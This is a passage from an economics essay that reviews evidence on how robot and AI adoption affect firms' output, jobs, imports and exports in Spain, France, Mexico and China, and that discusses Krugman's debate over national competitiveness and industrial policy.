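The industry totals differ partly because Acemoglu and colleagues followed only firms that operated throughout their five-year study period, while Aghion and colleagues also counted firms that opened or closed. Excluding those firms reduces the industry gain that Aghion and colleagues found from 0.93% to 0.59%.

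The studies agree that machines raise output per worker, and both studies that looked at automating firms' competitors found that those competitors lost jobs. The studies disagree about whether total employment rises or falls. Aghion and colleagues' broad measure is more relevant to a country that wants to rebuild an industry, since a new factory needs a whole production line, not just robots. But the measure mixes automation with augmentation, so their result is better evidence that modern equipment helps firms grow than that replacing workers helps them grow.

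### Spanish adopters and their rivals

Manufacturers in the Spanish survey report whether they use robots, so Koch and colleagues did not have to infer robot use from imports. They compared each firm's results before and after it adopted robots, and gave more weight to the adopters and non-adopters that were most alike beforehand.

Robots raised output by 20% to 25% and employment by about 10% within four years, though the survey asks about robots only every four years, so the true period could be as long as seven. Average pay did not change. Some of the output gain may come from adopters' earlier growth. Four years before adopting robots, these firms already had output 5% to 7% higher than expected, although that difference was not statistically significant.

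If output rises by 25% and employment by 10%, each unit takes 12% less labour. Labour costs fell by 5 to 7 cents per euro of output, before counting the cost of the robots. A saving of that size could be enough to take an order away from a French or Italian competitor with similar costs, but rarely from a supplier whose price is 30% lower, like many of those that take business away from American contract manufacturers.

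When robot users' share of sales in a Spanish industry rose from zero to half, firms without robots lost about 10% of their jobs and at least 17% of their output. They were also more likely to close.

### Whose customers do adopters win?

A country's share of world production rises only if its firms take sales from foreign firms. Suppose world sales of a product are 1,000 units. One home firm sells 100 units, other home firms sell another 100, and foreign firms sell 800. Each home firm employs one worker per unit. The first firm then buys robots, sells 25 more units and hires 10 more workers, in line with the Spanish estimates. World sales stay the same, so other firms, home or foreign, sell 25 fewer units.

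| Who loses the 25 units | Home output | Home share of world sales | Home jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one has automated yet | 200 | 20% | 200 |
| Other home firms | 200 | 20% | 185 |
| Half home firms, half foreign | 212.5 | 21.25% | 197.5 |
| Foreign firms | 225 | 22.5% | 210 |

The firm with robots looks equally successful in the last three rows. Employment in the home industry rises only if more than 15 of the 25 units come from foreign firms.

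A firm that automates can still help its country when it takes sales from weaker domestic firms. In the second row, the country makes the same amount with 15 fewer workers, who can do something else if they find jobs. Productivity at the Spanish firms that Koch and colleagues followed tripled between 1990 and 2016. They estimate that it would only have doubled without robots, and that a third of the difference came from work moving to firms with robots. The estimate covers only firms that survived all 27 years. The weaker firms might also have eventually lost those sales to imports, in which case the firm that automated kept the sales in the country.

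The best evidence on foreign rivals comes from comparing industries that face different amounts of import competition. In French industries with above-median import competition, Aghion and colleagues found that 1% more equipment went with 0.40% more jobs and 0.51% more sales. In the other industries, the figures were 0.17% and 0.19%, neither statistically different from zero. Individual firms that invested grew by similar amounts in both groups. This pattern would make sense if firms in sheltered industries mostly took customers from each other, while those in exposed industries took them from foreign producers.

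That comparison is weaker evidence of cause because it uses plain differences between industries from 1996 to 2017, not the changes at foreign machine makers. The gap between 0.40% and 0.17% is also imprecise. But Aghion and colleagues suggest that the gap could explain why Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment in American local labour markets. American firms have a larger home market, so when one automates, it is more likely to take sales from another American firm. *The Local Labor Market Effects of Modern Manufacturing Capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) reports that French areas with more investment in modern machines gained jobs and higher wages.

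The French evidence therefore supports part of the necessity argument, since investment in tradable industries seems to win sales from abroad. However, it comes from industries that France still had. An established firm already has suppliers, skilled staff and customers. A country trying to bring back an industry it had lost would have to recreate most of these. All these estimates also measure what a firm gains by investing more than others do. If foreign firms buy the same machines at the same time, much of the gain in market share disappears.

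### Robots and exports

Firms that automate export more. *Robot adoption and export performance* (Alguacil, Lo Turco and Martínez-Zarzoso, 2022) matched Spanish manufacturers that started using robots with similar ones that did not, and found that the adopters became much more likely to export. An earlier version of the study, *What Is so Special about Robots and Trade?* (2020), found that the adopters' export sales and the share of output they exported also rose. In France, Aghion and colleagues found that exports rose after large investments in equipment and that export prices were about 10% lower four years later. The lower prices suggest that firms passed some of their savings on to foreign customers.

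Higher exports at one firm can still overstate the gain to the country. Two Spanish tile makers may compete for the same customer in Germany, so one may simply take export sales from the other. The adopters in the Spanish study also became more likely to import. If a firm exports €25 million more but buys €10 million more in foreign parts, production in Spain rises by only €15 million.

Exporting also gives firms a reason to automate because it increases their sales. Koch and colleagues found no reliable evidence that robots raised output more at exporters than at other firms.

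### Firms that adopt AI

Evidence on AI is thinner, and little of it concerns market share. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that over 80% of surveyed firms reported no effect from AI on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Those years came before most of the recent improvement in AI agents, so the answers are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

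Executives in the survey expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4%, output rising by 0.8% and jobs falling by 0.7%. Spanish firms that adopted robots, by contrast, increased both output and employment. The forecasts may look less favourable to jobs partly because they are averages across many firms, so sales that one firm takes from another cancel out. Employees, unlike executives, expected jobs to increase, by 0.5%.

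The productivity gain from AI seems to depend on how a firm uses it. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) found that the average gain in one small open economy was slight, slow to arrive and short-lived. The gain was larger and lasted longer at firms that used AI for marketing, administration or computer security, or that automated office workflows.

A briefing paper from CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, finds that larger firms use AI mainly to increase sales abroad, while smaller firms gain more in their home market. As in the robot evidence, large firms are better placed to win foreign customers. Small firms could be taking sales at home from imports or from other local firms, and only sales taken from imports would raise the country's share of production.

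Researchers disagree about what counts as using AI, as they do about what counts as automation in French factories. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that some datasets cover firms that invent AI and others cover firms that use it, and that the choice of data can change the conclusion. A company that hires fifty AI engineers and one that rents a chatbot may both appear as adopters, but they are unlikely to grow in the same way.

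AI can also raise exports without replacing production workers. *Learning by AI* (Antoniades, He and colleagues) links Chinese customs records to millions of job advertisements to identify exporters that were hiring AI staff for sales, marketing and data analysis. In the paper's model, AI helps these firms work out what different foreign customers want. A factory that exports more as a result needs more production workers, unless it also automates production.

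## Do low-wage countries lose their advantage as robots get cheaper?

When a French or Spanish factory automates and wins orders, another factory loses them, and for tradable goods that factory may be in a poorer country. The American commentator Matthew Yglesias goes further in *We may miss the sweatshops*, published in The Argument. He writes that nobody buys socks because they feel a connection to the person who made them, so human workers will lose the whole market "the second a robot can do it cheaper."

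Yglesias worries about how poor countries will develop if rich ones stop needing cheap labour. Britain first grew rich on textiles, and almost every country that industrialised later started with them too, because making clothes takes many workers and fairly simple machines. Japan industrialised faster than Britain, South Korea faster than Japan, and China faster still, since latecomers could import machinery and expertise and sell to countries that were already rich. A job in a clothing factory pays badly, but often better than subsistence farming. Without such jobs, poor countries would lose their first step towards industrialising, and some might have little left to export except minerals. A government funded by minerals has less reason to care whether its people prosper.

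Low-wage countries don't necessarily lose their factories when robots become cheaper than their workers, because those factories can use robots too. The owner of a sock factory in Bangladesh already has a building, yarn suppliers and foreign customers. If the owner buys a robot that makes socks more cheaply than the workers do, Bangladesh loses jobs but keeps the factory. Production moves to Ohio only if being close to American customers is worth more than those existing advantages.

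Yglesias sees some hope for poor countries because they have domestic markets and cheap AI could give their firms expertise they now have to import. It could also improve their schools and health care. One reader replied that communities could pool their money for a few robots and use the earnings to buy more. That works only if the first robots pay for themselves. In a town where labour costs $2 an hour, a robot that costs $6 an hour loses money on any job a local worker can do equally well. AI software that does the work of a missing engineer or accountant looks more promising, since skilled people are scarce there and the software needs no factory.

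There is little evidence that robots will ever sew more cheaply than workers in poor countries. Textiles, clothing and footwear were among the least automated industries in Spain between 1990 and 2016 (Stapleton and Webb, 2021, *Automation, trade and multinational activity*). In China, robot installations in the textile industry fell by 92% in 2025 (Popa, 2026, *Europe is moving ahead more slowly*). One year's fall is weak evidence, because installations in small markets vary a lot from year to year. In the Chinese food industry, for example, they rose 86% in 2024 and then fell 37%. Even so, such a steep fall would be unlikely in an industry about to replace its workers with robots.

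Adidas tried to bring shoemaking home by opening two highly automated "Speedfactories", in Germany and Atlanta. Together they made 500,000 pairs a year with about 160 workers, whereas a typical factory abroad would employ more than 1,000. In 2019 the company announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia.

### The robot reserve army

Robots could harm workers in poor countries without taking their jobs. In *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army*, a paper for the Center for Global Development think tank, Schlogl and Sumner (2018) expected stagnant wages and shrinking industry more than mass unemployment. They adapted a model by the economist Arthur Lewis, in which a poor country's factories can keep hiring farm workers without raising pay because so many want a better job. In their version, robots add an unlimited supply of artificial workers. People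 who can't find work on farms or in factories crowd into services and push wages down there.

As in Restrepo's model, the cost of the machine limits how much workers can be paid. If a robot costs $6 an hour and a worker $2, wages can triple before the employer prefers the robot. If the robot's cost falls to $2.50, wages can rise by only a quarter. The employer may never buy a robot, in which case the workers keep their jobs but do not get the pay rises that factory workers in South Korea got.

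Schlogl and Sumner cite a World Bank estimate that existing technology could automate 1.8 billion jobs in developing countries, about two thirds of the total. The share is higher than in rich countries because so much of the work is routine farming. They warn against treating this as a forecast, since employers also have to consider whether automation is profitable and legal, and how unions and the public will react. In Indonesia, electronic payment put 20,000 motorway toll booth jobs at risk, and the finance minister raised the possibility of a universal basic income. But toll booths are easy to automate at any wage, while a robot that weeds small rice fields has to compete with some of the cheapest labour in the world.

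### Mexican towns and American robots

Mexico is the best place to look for evidence that robots harm low-wage exporters. American firms have long shipped parts to Mexican factories, which assemble them and send the finished goods back. Maquiladoras, the main type of export factory, employed 4% of Mexico's manufacturing workers in 1980 and 28% in 2002.

Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, compared local labour markets across Mexico between 1990 and 2015. For each one, he added up its exposure to American robots in every industry:

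exposure = share of local jobs in the industry's export factories × competing US robots per Mexican export worker

Faber counted competing robots by multiplying the number of robots added in an American industry by that industry's initial reliance on Mexican imports. If an industry adds 10,000 robots and Mexican imports are worth 5% of its output, the count is 500. If Mexico has 50,000 export workers in that industry, there are 10 competing robots per thousand export workers. A town with a fifth of its jobs in those factories then has an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers.

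American firms might have bought robots because of events in Mexico, so Faber predicted their purchases from robot purchases in other countries, and each industry's reliance on Mexico from a general measure of how much it produces abroad.

In an area with average exposure, the share of people in work grew by 0.43 percentage points less than it would have with no exposure. Across Mexico that comes to about 270,000 fewer jobs, assuming areas with no exposure lost no jobs. Machine operators with little education lost the most. Exports and the number of export factories fell by similar proportions, which suggests trade was the cause. Some of these jobs may never have existed, because Faber can't distinguish factories that left Mexico from factories that would otherwise have opened there.

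In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (2019), Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler studied Mexican export records from 2004 to 2014. One more American robot per thousand workers cut the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. The United States added only about half a robot per thousand workers over those years, so the actual loss was probably 3% to 4%. They found no effect on the number of people in paid employment. The two studies agree about exports but not about jobs, perhaps because workers found other jobs in the shorter and later period.

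American firms had reasons not to put their robots in Mexico. Faber points out that installing a robot and fitting it into a production line adds 40% to 150% to its price, and that specialists who can do this are easier to find in the United States. Low Mexican wages also save little once a robot does the work, and the goods still have to cross the border.

### Spanish firms that bought robots and imported more

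Stapleton and Webb found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots bought more from poor countries, which suggests that robots don't generally bring work back from abroad. They used the same survey as Koch and colleagues. Because successful firms buy more robots, Stapleton and Webb used the text of robot patents to identify which tasks robots became able to do, and when. A firm whose workers did those tasks gained a reason to automate that had nothing to do with its own sales.

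Robots led these firms to import more from lower-income countries, defined here as Latin America and all other countries outside the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Adopters also opened more subsidiaries there. Cilekoglu, Moreno and Ramos (2021), in *The Impact of Robot Adoption on Global Sourcing*, likewise found that Spanish adopters bought more parts and materials between 2006 and 2016, both in Spain and abroad. Purchases from independent foreign suppliers grew most, and those from the firms' own foreign subsidiaries grew least.

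The explanation is growth. A robot may replace some imported parts, but a firm that sells more products needs more of all the others:

imports after = imports before × (1 + growth in sales) × (1 − share of imports the robots replace)

Koch and colleagues estimated that robots raised Spanish firms' output by up to 25%. If a firm's sales grow that much, its imports fall only if robots replace more than a fifth of what it imports for each unit of output. If a firm already welded car seats in Spain, a welding robot replaces no imports, and making a quarter more seats takes a quarter more fabric, foam and bolts. Arias, César and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial automation as a driver of job creation*, also argue that automation increases demand for imported raw materials and standard parts.

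Growth can also make a firm start buying abroad. Suppose finding and managing a foreign supplier costs $50,000 a year and saves $40 on each product. A firm that sells 1,000 products a year would save only $40,000, so it stays with its Spanish supplier. If robots elsewhere in the factory lift sales to 1,400, the savings rise to $56,000 and the firm switches.

In Stapleton and Webb's data, the effect of robots depended on whether a firm bought them before or after it began importing heavily from lower-income countries. Firms that bought robots first went on to import more from those countries. Firms that already relied on those countries imported about as much from them as before, but these goods became a smaller share of their total imports. For those firms, robots did take over some foreign work, but higher sales made up for it.

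Bringing the work home also has costs that a wage comparison leaves out. In Cilekoglu and colleagues' model, a firm must pay for new buildings and equipment to make its own parts, and the cost rises with the number of parts it needs. That investment can be worthwhile if robots are much more productive than foreign workers, or if freight and supervision are expensive. Otherwise the firm keeps its supplier.

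### Why Mexico and Spain differ

Stapleton and Webb suggest two reasons for the conflict with the Mexican results. First, more American firms may have moved work abroad before they automated, so their robots would have replaced foreign labour. Second, studies of firms that adopt robots miss what happens to their competitors. Suppose every firm imports goods worth 20% of its sales, but firms with robots get a tenth of those imports from lower-income countries and firms without robots get half. If $1 million of sales moves from firms without robots to firms with them, the firms with robots import $20,000 more from lower-income countries, but their competitors import $100,000 less, so the country's total imports from lower-income countries fall by $80,000.

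What the poorer country sells probably also matters. Much of Mexico's trade consists of assembling finished goods, which robots near the customer might do instead. Stemmler's research on Brazil is consistent with this. Faber reports its finding that foreign robots reduced Brazil's exports of finished goods and its manufacturing employment, while Cilekoglu and colleagues cite it for job gains from increased trade in inputs. In Colombia, Kugler and colleagues found that American robots hurt workers in areas that depended on exports.

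Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018) found that using more robots led rich countries, on average, to import more from developing countries and to increase their own exports even more. In the United States, however, imports from developing countries did not increase. On this evidence, robots have not ended trade between rich and poor countries, but they have taken work from Mexico. All the data stop by 2016, when robots were clumsier and harder to program than they are now.

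### How many robots China has

Chinese factories installed more industrial robots in 2025 than the rest of the world combined, although these studies treat robots as something rich countries buy. The installation figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which summarises its World Robotics 2026 report. The world totals come from Popa. Figures for robot density, the number of working robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, come from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*.

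| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | about 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| Mexico | under 5,200 | −7% | 64 |
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 152 |

In April 2026 the International Federation of Robotics adopted new official employment data and put China's robot density at 166 robots per 10,000 factory workers for 2024, 22nd in the world. Many reports still say that China has overtaken Germany and Japan, relying on the federation's older figure of 470 for 2023, from *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years*. The blogger ameliakmichael worked backwards from that figure in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* and found that it assumed only 37 million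 factory workers, which seems to leave out private and rural companies. China's economic census counted 105 million, which cuts the 2023 density to 167.

Small changes in density may be unreliable in other countries too. South Korea's figure was 1,220 a year earlier, and it seems more likely that the drop came from a change in the data than from Korean factories scrapping an eighth of their robots.

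Robot density reflects purchases that factories have made over many years. Current purchases can be compared by dividing 2025 installations by the number of factory workers (ameliakmichael's employment figures for 2023 and 2024). China installed about 34 robots for every 10,000 factory workers, the United States about 30 and Japan about 35. So Chinese factories now add robots about as fast per worker as American ones, despite paying much lower wages.

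### Why China automates with lower wages

The break-even wage explains part of this. The robot in the earlier example costs $6 an hour on two shifts, and Chinese factory labour costs a little under $7, so a small change in either cost determines whether a factory buys the robot.

Chinese wages have also been rising, and a robot lasts for years. If labour costs $5 an hour today and rises 8% a year, it will average about $7.24 an hour over ten years, so a robot that costs $6 an hour is worth buying even though it is more expensive than a worker at first. This fits the earlier finding that Chinese firms began to respond to minimum wages only after 2008, once pay had risen.

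China is ageing as well. The robotics federation expects labour shortages to help China's robot market grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on ageing makes this plausible, but the federation represents robot makers, so its forecast is likely to be optimistic.

China's robot boom began before its national robotics strategy, which started ten years ago, could have had much effect. Chinese factories installed 14,978 robots in 2010 and 96,500 in 2016, a sixfold rise, and installations have grown less than fourfold since. Jane Heffner, the federation's president and an executive at Teradyne Robotics, credits the strategy for the boom. Government support can tip a close decision. A 20% subsidy on the $150,000 robot system in the earlier example would lower its cost from $6 an hour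 to $5.25. Local subsidies may have helped in this way between 2010 and 2016.

Some factories would want robots at almost any wage, because they need to make thousands of identical welds or place tiny parts precisely. The economists Ma, Yu and Zhang cite research on 53 rich and developing economies which found that robots improved the quality of exports. In 2025 the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries bought 72% of China's new robots, and electronics and cars are heavy users of robots in rich countries too. China has many robots partly because it has so much of the industry that uses them.

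China also makes robots. Chinese suppliers' share of the home market rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, and to 85% in metal and machinery, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. The overall share slipped to 55% in 2025 because foreign brands grew faster. A local supplier can send an engineer the same day, and Chinese engineers cost less than American ones. This could matter more than the price of the robot arm, since installation and programming often cost more than the arm. Government strategy may have had more effect by helping robot makers than by persuading factories to buy robots.

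Rising wages and the mix of industries seem to be the strongest explanations, and local robot makers seem increasingly important. A large car industry and moderate wages don't seem to be enough by themselves. Mexico has both, but its factories have a third as many robots per worker as China's, and its installations have fallen for three years. India installed almost 10,500 robots in 2025, more than any European country except Germany, and its installations have grown 27% a year since 2020. So some low-wage countries can automate quickly, but there is no sign yet that the poorest ones will.

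### Chinese jobs when exports slowed

China has already been through one slowdown in the growth of foreign demand. Its manufacturing exports grew 30% in 2010 but shrank 7% in 2016. In *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025) asked whether robots made the slowdown better or worse for workers. Robots could have protected jobs by keeping firms competitive, or they could have helped firms short of orders cut staff faster.

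Ma and colleagues compared Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below a province, by how much their exports per worker changed and how many robots their firms had imported at the start. A local boom or slump could affect both, so they predicted exports from other countries' trade, and robots from each industry's robot installations outside China.

After an average export shock, employment was about 0.16 percentage points higher in a prefecture at the 75th percentile for robot use than in one at the 25th. This effect is small but favourable to workers. The gains went disproportionately to educated workers, and firms hired more managers with degrees.

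Firms in prefectures with more robots also sold more, but the extra sales were mainly inside China, and the firms did not regain their foreign customers. China's large domestic market gave them somewhere else to sell, which supports Yglesias's point that developing countries can sell to themselves. Bangladesh has less room to do this because its own market is far smaller.

The result also complicates American tariff policy. A Chinese factory that loses American orders may keep its robots running on domestic orders. It can then spread their cost over a large output and remain a strong competitor in every other market.

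### Automating to keep up

Vance and Lutnick's plan works best against a rival that keeps its old methods because its workers are too cheap to replace. China no longer does this in electronics, cars and machinery. In the earlier example, the high-wage factory was still $25 behind when both sides automated, and much further behind if it refused to automate. High-wage factories in these industries therefore almost have to automate to survive, but to win production back they also need something more, such as a tariff, lower freight costs or a product that Chinese factories can't match.

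The United States still has about 1.7 times as many robots per factory worker as China. If both countries' robot densities keep growing at their 2025 rates, 16% in China and 5% in the United States, China will catch up in about five years. Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation, also expects China to "advance quickly", according to The Robot Report. Any American advantage that depends on having more robots per worker is shrinking, though having more robots doesn't necessarily mean lower costs.

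In clothing, by contrast, Bangladesh's factories have not automated. Automation may be necessary to bring the industry back to the United States, but no machine can yet do that at a low enough price.

Mexico offers the best support for the argument. Robots in the United States seem to have kept or attracted production that would otherwise have gone to Mexico. But this happened over 25 years, and Mexico borders the United States and bought few robots of its own. The production may not have brought many jobs to the United States. Faber cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that each new robot there reduced employment by six workers.

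A company deciding on a new American factory also has to consider how many robots its competitors will buy while it builds. Even at the lower end of the federation's forecast, Chinese factories will install about another 1.6 million robots by the end of 2029. American factories would install about 154,000 in the same four years if they kept buying at the 2025 rate.

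## Can a country choose not to compete by automating?

American factories would have to buy robots about ten times as fast as they do now to match the number that Chinese factories are likely to install by the end of 2029. The United States could instead leave some manufacturing industries to China, import their goods and employ its own people in other work. Some economists see little wrong with that, because they don't think countries compete the way firms do.

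### Countries and corporations

The best-known version of this view comes from the economist Paul Krugman, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on trade. In *Competitiveness*, Krugman (1994) objected to President Clinton's comparison of a country to a big corporation in a global market. Unlike a corporation, a country doesn't go out of business when it can't pay its workers, suppliers and lenders. Pepsi's success usually hurts Coca-Cola, because the two companies' workers buy very little of each other's products. But Americans and Europeans are each other's customers and suppliers, so Americans can gain when European factories improve.

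A trade surplus is a poor measure of success too. Mexico ran huge surpluses in the 1980s because foreigners had stopped lending to it and it had to pay interest on its debts.

Krugman accepted that foreign competition could in principle make a country poorer. If Americans could sell their exports only by repeatedly cutting prices, they would produce more each year but be able to buy less with their output. To see whether this had happened, he compared growth in output per hour with growth in what that output could buy, including imports.

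| Growth per year, United States | 1959–73 | 1973–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.85% | 0.73% |
| Purchasing power per hour | 1.87% | 0.65% |

The gap in the second period is 0.08 percentage points a year, or about 1.4% over 17 years. Americans' living standards had almost stopped rising, but 91% of the slowdown came from weaker productivity growth at home. Krugman found similar results for Europe and Japan. Exports were only about 10% of American output, so most of what Americans consumed did not depend on how well they sold abroad.

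Krugman also checked the economist Lester Thurow's claim that trade deficits had caused a 6% fall in American real wages. Thurow said the deficits had pushed a million people out of factory jobs that paid 30% more than service jobs. But a million people were less than 1% of American workers, so even on Thurow's figures the average wage would have fallen by less than 0.3%. That is a good answer to a claim about the average, but the million workers would still have taken a large pay cut, and Krugman returned to them 25 years later.

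If living standards depend on productivity at home, a country has reason to automate whether or not it has rivals, because it gains from producing more per hour. Krugman thought slow productivity growth in services was the main thing holding back American living standards, and worried that an obsession with competitiveness would direct research money to manufacturing instead. On this reasoning, a country that gives up on making phones might still gain a great deal from automating hospital paperwork.

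### Trading machines for shirts

A country can sell abroad even when it can't match foreign costs in most industries. Suppose two countries make machines and shirts, labour is the only cost, and wages are $30 an hour at home and $5 abroad.

| | Machine | Shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work at home | 1 | 2 |
| Cost at home | $30 | $60 |
| Hours of work abroad | 10 | 4 |
| Cost abroad | $50 | $20 |

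Home workers are faster at both, but home sells machines and buys shirts. An hour of making machines earns $30, which buys one and a half imported shirts, while an hour of sewing would produce half a shirt. Economists call this comparative advantage. Each country does best by making the goods in which its lead is greatest or its lag is smallest.

The pattern holds as long as the home wage is between 2 and 10 times the foreign wage, and in the example it is 6 times. Foreign machines would be cheaper than home-made ones if the ratio were above 10, and home-made shirts would be cheaper than imported ones if it were below 2.

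Now suppose foreign factories automate and need only 5 hours to make a machine. The price of a foreign machine falls from $50 to $25, and nobody will pay $30 for one made at home. Home workers can accept a wage of $25 an hour, or their employers can find a way to make a machine in 50 minutes, which costs $25 in labour at the old wage.

So the country can refuse to automate and still have something to sell, but its wage falls from 6 times the foreign wage to 5 times. An hour's pay still buys one home-made machine, because machines have become cheaper too, but it buys only 1.25 shirts instead of 1.5. Living standards fall by about 4% if imports make up a fifth of what people buy, and by about 2% if they make up a tenth.

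The adjustment doesn't require anyone to take a cut in cash pay. If foreign wages rise from $5 to $6 instead, a foreign machine again costs $30 and a shirt costs $24, so an hour's pay at home again buys 1.25 shirts. Krugman expected this kind of adjustment because higher productivity in Japan had mainly raised Japanese wages.

Automating may not be better either, because cutting the time to 50 minutes takes equipment. If the equipment adds more than about $4.17 to the cost of each machine, home workers earn more by accepting the $25 wage than by working in an automated factory that has to sell at the same price.

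The outcome depends on which foreign industry improves. If foreign factories halve the time needed to make a shirt, the price drops to $10 and an hour's pay at home buys three shirts instead of one and a half. But if they cut the time needed to make a machine to an hour and a half, a foreign machine costs $7.50, and home workers can earn at most $10 an hour, by sewing shirts. That wage buys more machines than before but only half a shirt, the amount they can sew in an hour. They are no worse off than they would be without trade, but they have lost nearly all they had gained from cheap shirts.

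Kevin Fletcher makes the same distinction in an article for the IMF (2025). A small country that depends on exporting one type of robot could be devastated if foreigners invent a better one. Large economies such as the United States, China and the European Union trade a wide range of goods, so foreign progress makes both their exports and their imports cheaper, and the net effect is usually modest.

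### Skills that a country can lose

The hours in the table depend on practice, because people learn to make machines by making them. If the home country stops making them for twenty years, its engineers retire, its suppliers close, and a machine that once took an hour to make may take five.

The economist Benjamin Friedman raised this problem in The New York Review of Books in October 1994, using Krugman's own academic work. American companies dominated the aircraft industry because the country had many people who knew how to build aircraft, and it had those people because it dominated the industry. Military orders during the Second World War and the early Cold War started this process, but the lead lasted long after those orders could explain it. Another country might find it impossible to start an aircraft industry without government support, and Europe managed it only by supporting Airbus.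 If governments can create an advantage like this, it may be a mistake to assume that today's pattern of trade is the best one.

Thurow argued in MIT News in 1995 that private firms pay for research that brings a return within five to seven years, but not for the 20 to 30 years of work needed to create an industry such as biotechnology. He argued that no firm would invest in the two decades of schooling a PhD requires either, and that public spending on both would help determine which countries got the high-wage industries.

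Krugman did not really dispute the theory. Robert Kuttner pointed out in The American Prospect that Krugman had once recommended subsidies for a few strategic high-technology sectors, with perhaps $10 billion a year for industrial research. But Krugman doubted that politicians would choose well. Friedman largely shared the doubt, and expected subsidies to go to influential people rather than important activities. The US government's attempt to develop synthetic fuels in the late 1970s was the standard example of a bad choice.

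The debate has continued since. In *Why America Should Compete to Win in Advanced Industries* (2022), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours automation, disputes the idea that trade benefits everyone even when a country loses high-wage industries. In *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness*, the political economist Colin Hay argues that Krugman criticised the wrong idea. Hay thinks policymakers rarely meant by competitiveness what Krugman supposed, and that the harmful idea is treating competitiveness as a matter of cutting costs.

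### What Krugman changed his mind about

Krugman has moved much closer to his critics' view. In *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization* (2019), he said that he and others had made a major mistake by studying broad classes of workers, such as those without a degree, instead of particular industries and towns. After 2000 the American trade deficit grew quickly. He estimated that this reduced manufacturing's share of the economy by about 1.5 percentage points, which explains more than half of the roughly 20% fall in factory jobs between 1997 and 2005.

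Krugman opposed new tariffs in 2019 because companies had built their factories assuming trade would stay open, and closing it would cause a second round of disruption. By January 2026 he wanted governments to act, and *China's Trade Surplus, Part III* (Krugman, 2026) gives three grounds for supporting an industry against Chinese imports: its rapid decline would badly disrupt workers' lives, the country needs it for national security, or it may be one of the industries of the future.

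The security argument has changed most since 1994. China has used its control of rare-earth processing to put pressure on the United States, Japan and the EU in trade disputes. In a dispute with the Dutch government, it threatened to withhold chips that Europe's carmakers needed. Low import prices do not reflect the risk of such threats, so buying the cheapest chip may be bad for a country even when it is good for the company.

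*On Paul Krugman on China's Manufacturing Trade Surplus* (2026), a post on the free-trade blog Cafe Hayek, questions whether Chinese imports were unusually disruptive. American manufacturers laid off or discharged 1.6% of their workers in an average month between 1958 and 1980, but only 1.1% between December 2000 and November 2025. Factory work was never secure, but a national average can't show whether job losses were concentrated in a few towns with no other large employer, as Krugman argues they were. The layoff rate also excludes jobs that disappear when firms don't replace workers who leave.

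Krugman's three grounds are more useful than a general view about competitiveness because they can be applied to one industry at a time. Memory chips qualify on security grounds. The United States loses little by importing T-shirts, because they don't matter for security and few Americans still make them.

### Specialising in something else

The United States shows the harm that giving up industries quickly can do. Krugman estimates that Chinese imports eliminated well over a million jobs between the late 1990s and about 2010. Health care and other industries created enough new jobs to keep total employment from falling, but most of the displaced workers and their towns did not benefit. The loss was small for the country as a whole, but it fell on people who had no say in the decision, and nobody required those who gained to compensate them.

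Europe has let the United States take the lead in information technology, and seems to have lost less by it than might be expected. Krugman (2025), in *Europe's Tech Lag*, argues that faster productivity growth in American technology companies need not make Americans richer than Europeans, provided the companies compete, because competition forces them to pass their savings on to customers everywhere. Texans do not seem to regard California's lead as a problem, although output per worker has grown much faster in California than in Texas since 1998.

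The same reasoning would apply to cheap AI labour. A country without its own AI companies could still rent AI agents at a competitive price and get most of the benefit. It would be in trouble if a few suppliers stopped competing, or if a foreign government could cut off the service. Krugman worries more about Chinese dominance for that reason.

### Wage restraint

Fletcher explains how a country with widespread collective bargaining can cut its export prices by holding down wage growth, if firms don't keep all the savings as profit. The usual example is Germany in the 2000s, where unions accepted small pay rises and the Hartz reforms reduced labour costs further.

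Wage restraint lowers an exporter's prices by a smaller percentage than it lowers pay. Suppose that after some years of restraint, pay is 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, and labour accounts for a quarter of the exporter's costs. The exporter can then cut its prices by 2%. If its domestic suppliers hold down pay as well, the cut may be 4% or 5%. That can win orders from a French or Italian competitor with similar costs, but it makes little difference against a Chinese one. In the earlier example of a $100 import, a home factory without the machine would have to cut its wage from $30 to $5 to match the price.

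Wage restraint also had a side effect on technology, as foreign machine makers that sold mainly to Germany filed relatively fewer automation patents after the Hartz reforms. It did not keep German labour costs low permanently either. By 2024, Germany's unit labour costs in manufacturing were well above average.

### A cheaper currency

Between 2010 and 2024, the weaker yen made Japanese exporters far cheaper without requiring wage cuts or new robots. But by 2024 an hour of factory labour could buy about 41% less of anything priced in dollars, such as oil or imported food. Living standards fell much less, because Japanese households buy mostly Japanese goods and services.

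A cheap currency doesn't guarantee a better trade balance. Friedman noted that the dollar fell 12% against the yen in the first months of 1994, yet the American trade deficit was large and growing. Fletcher explains why with an accounting identity:

exports − imports = national saving − domestic investment

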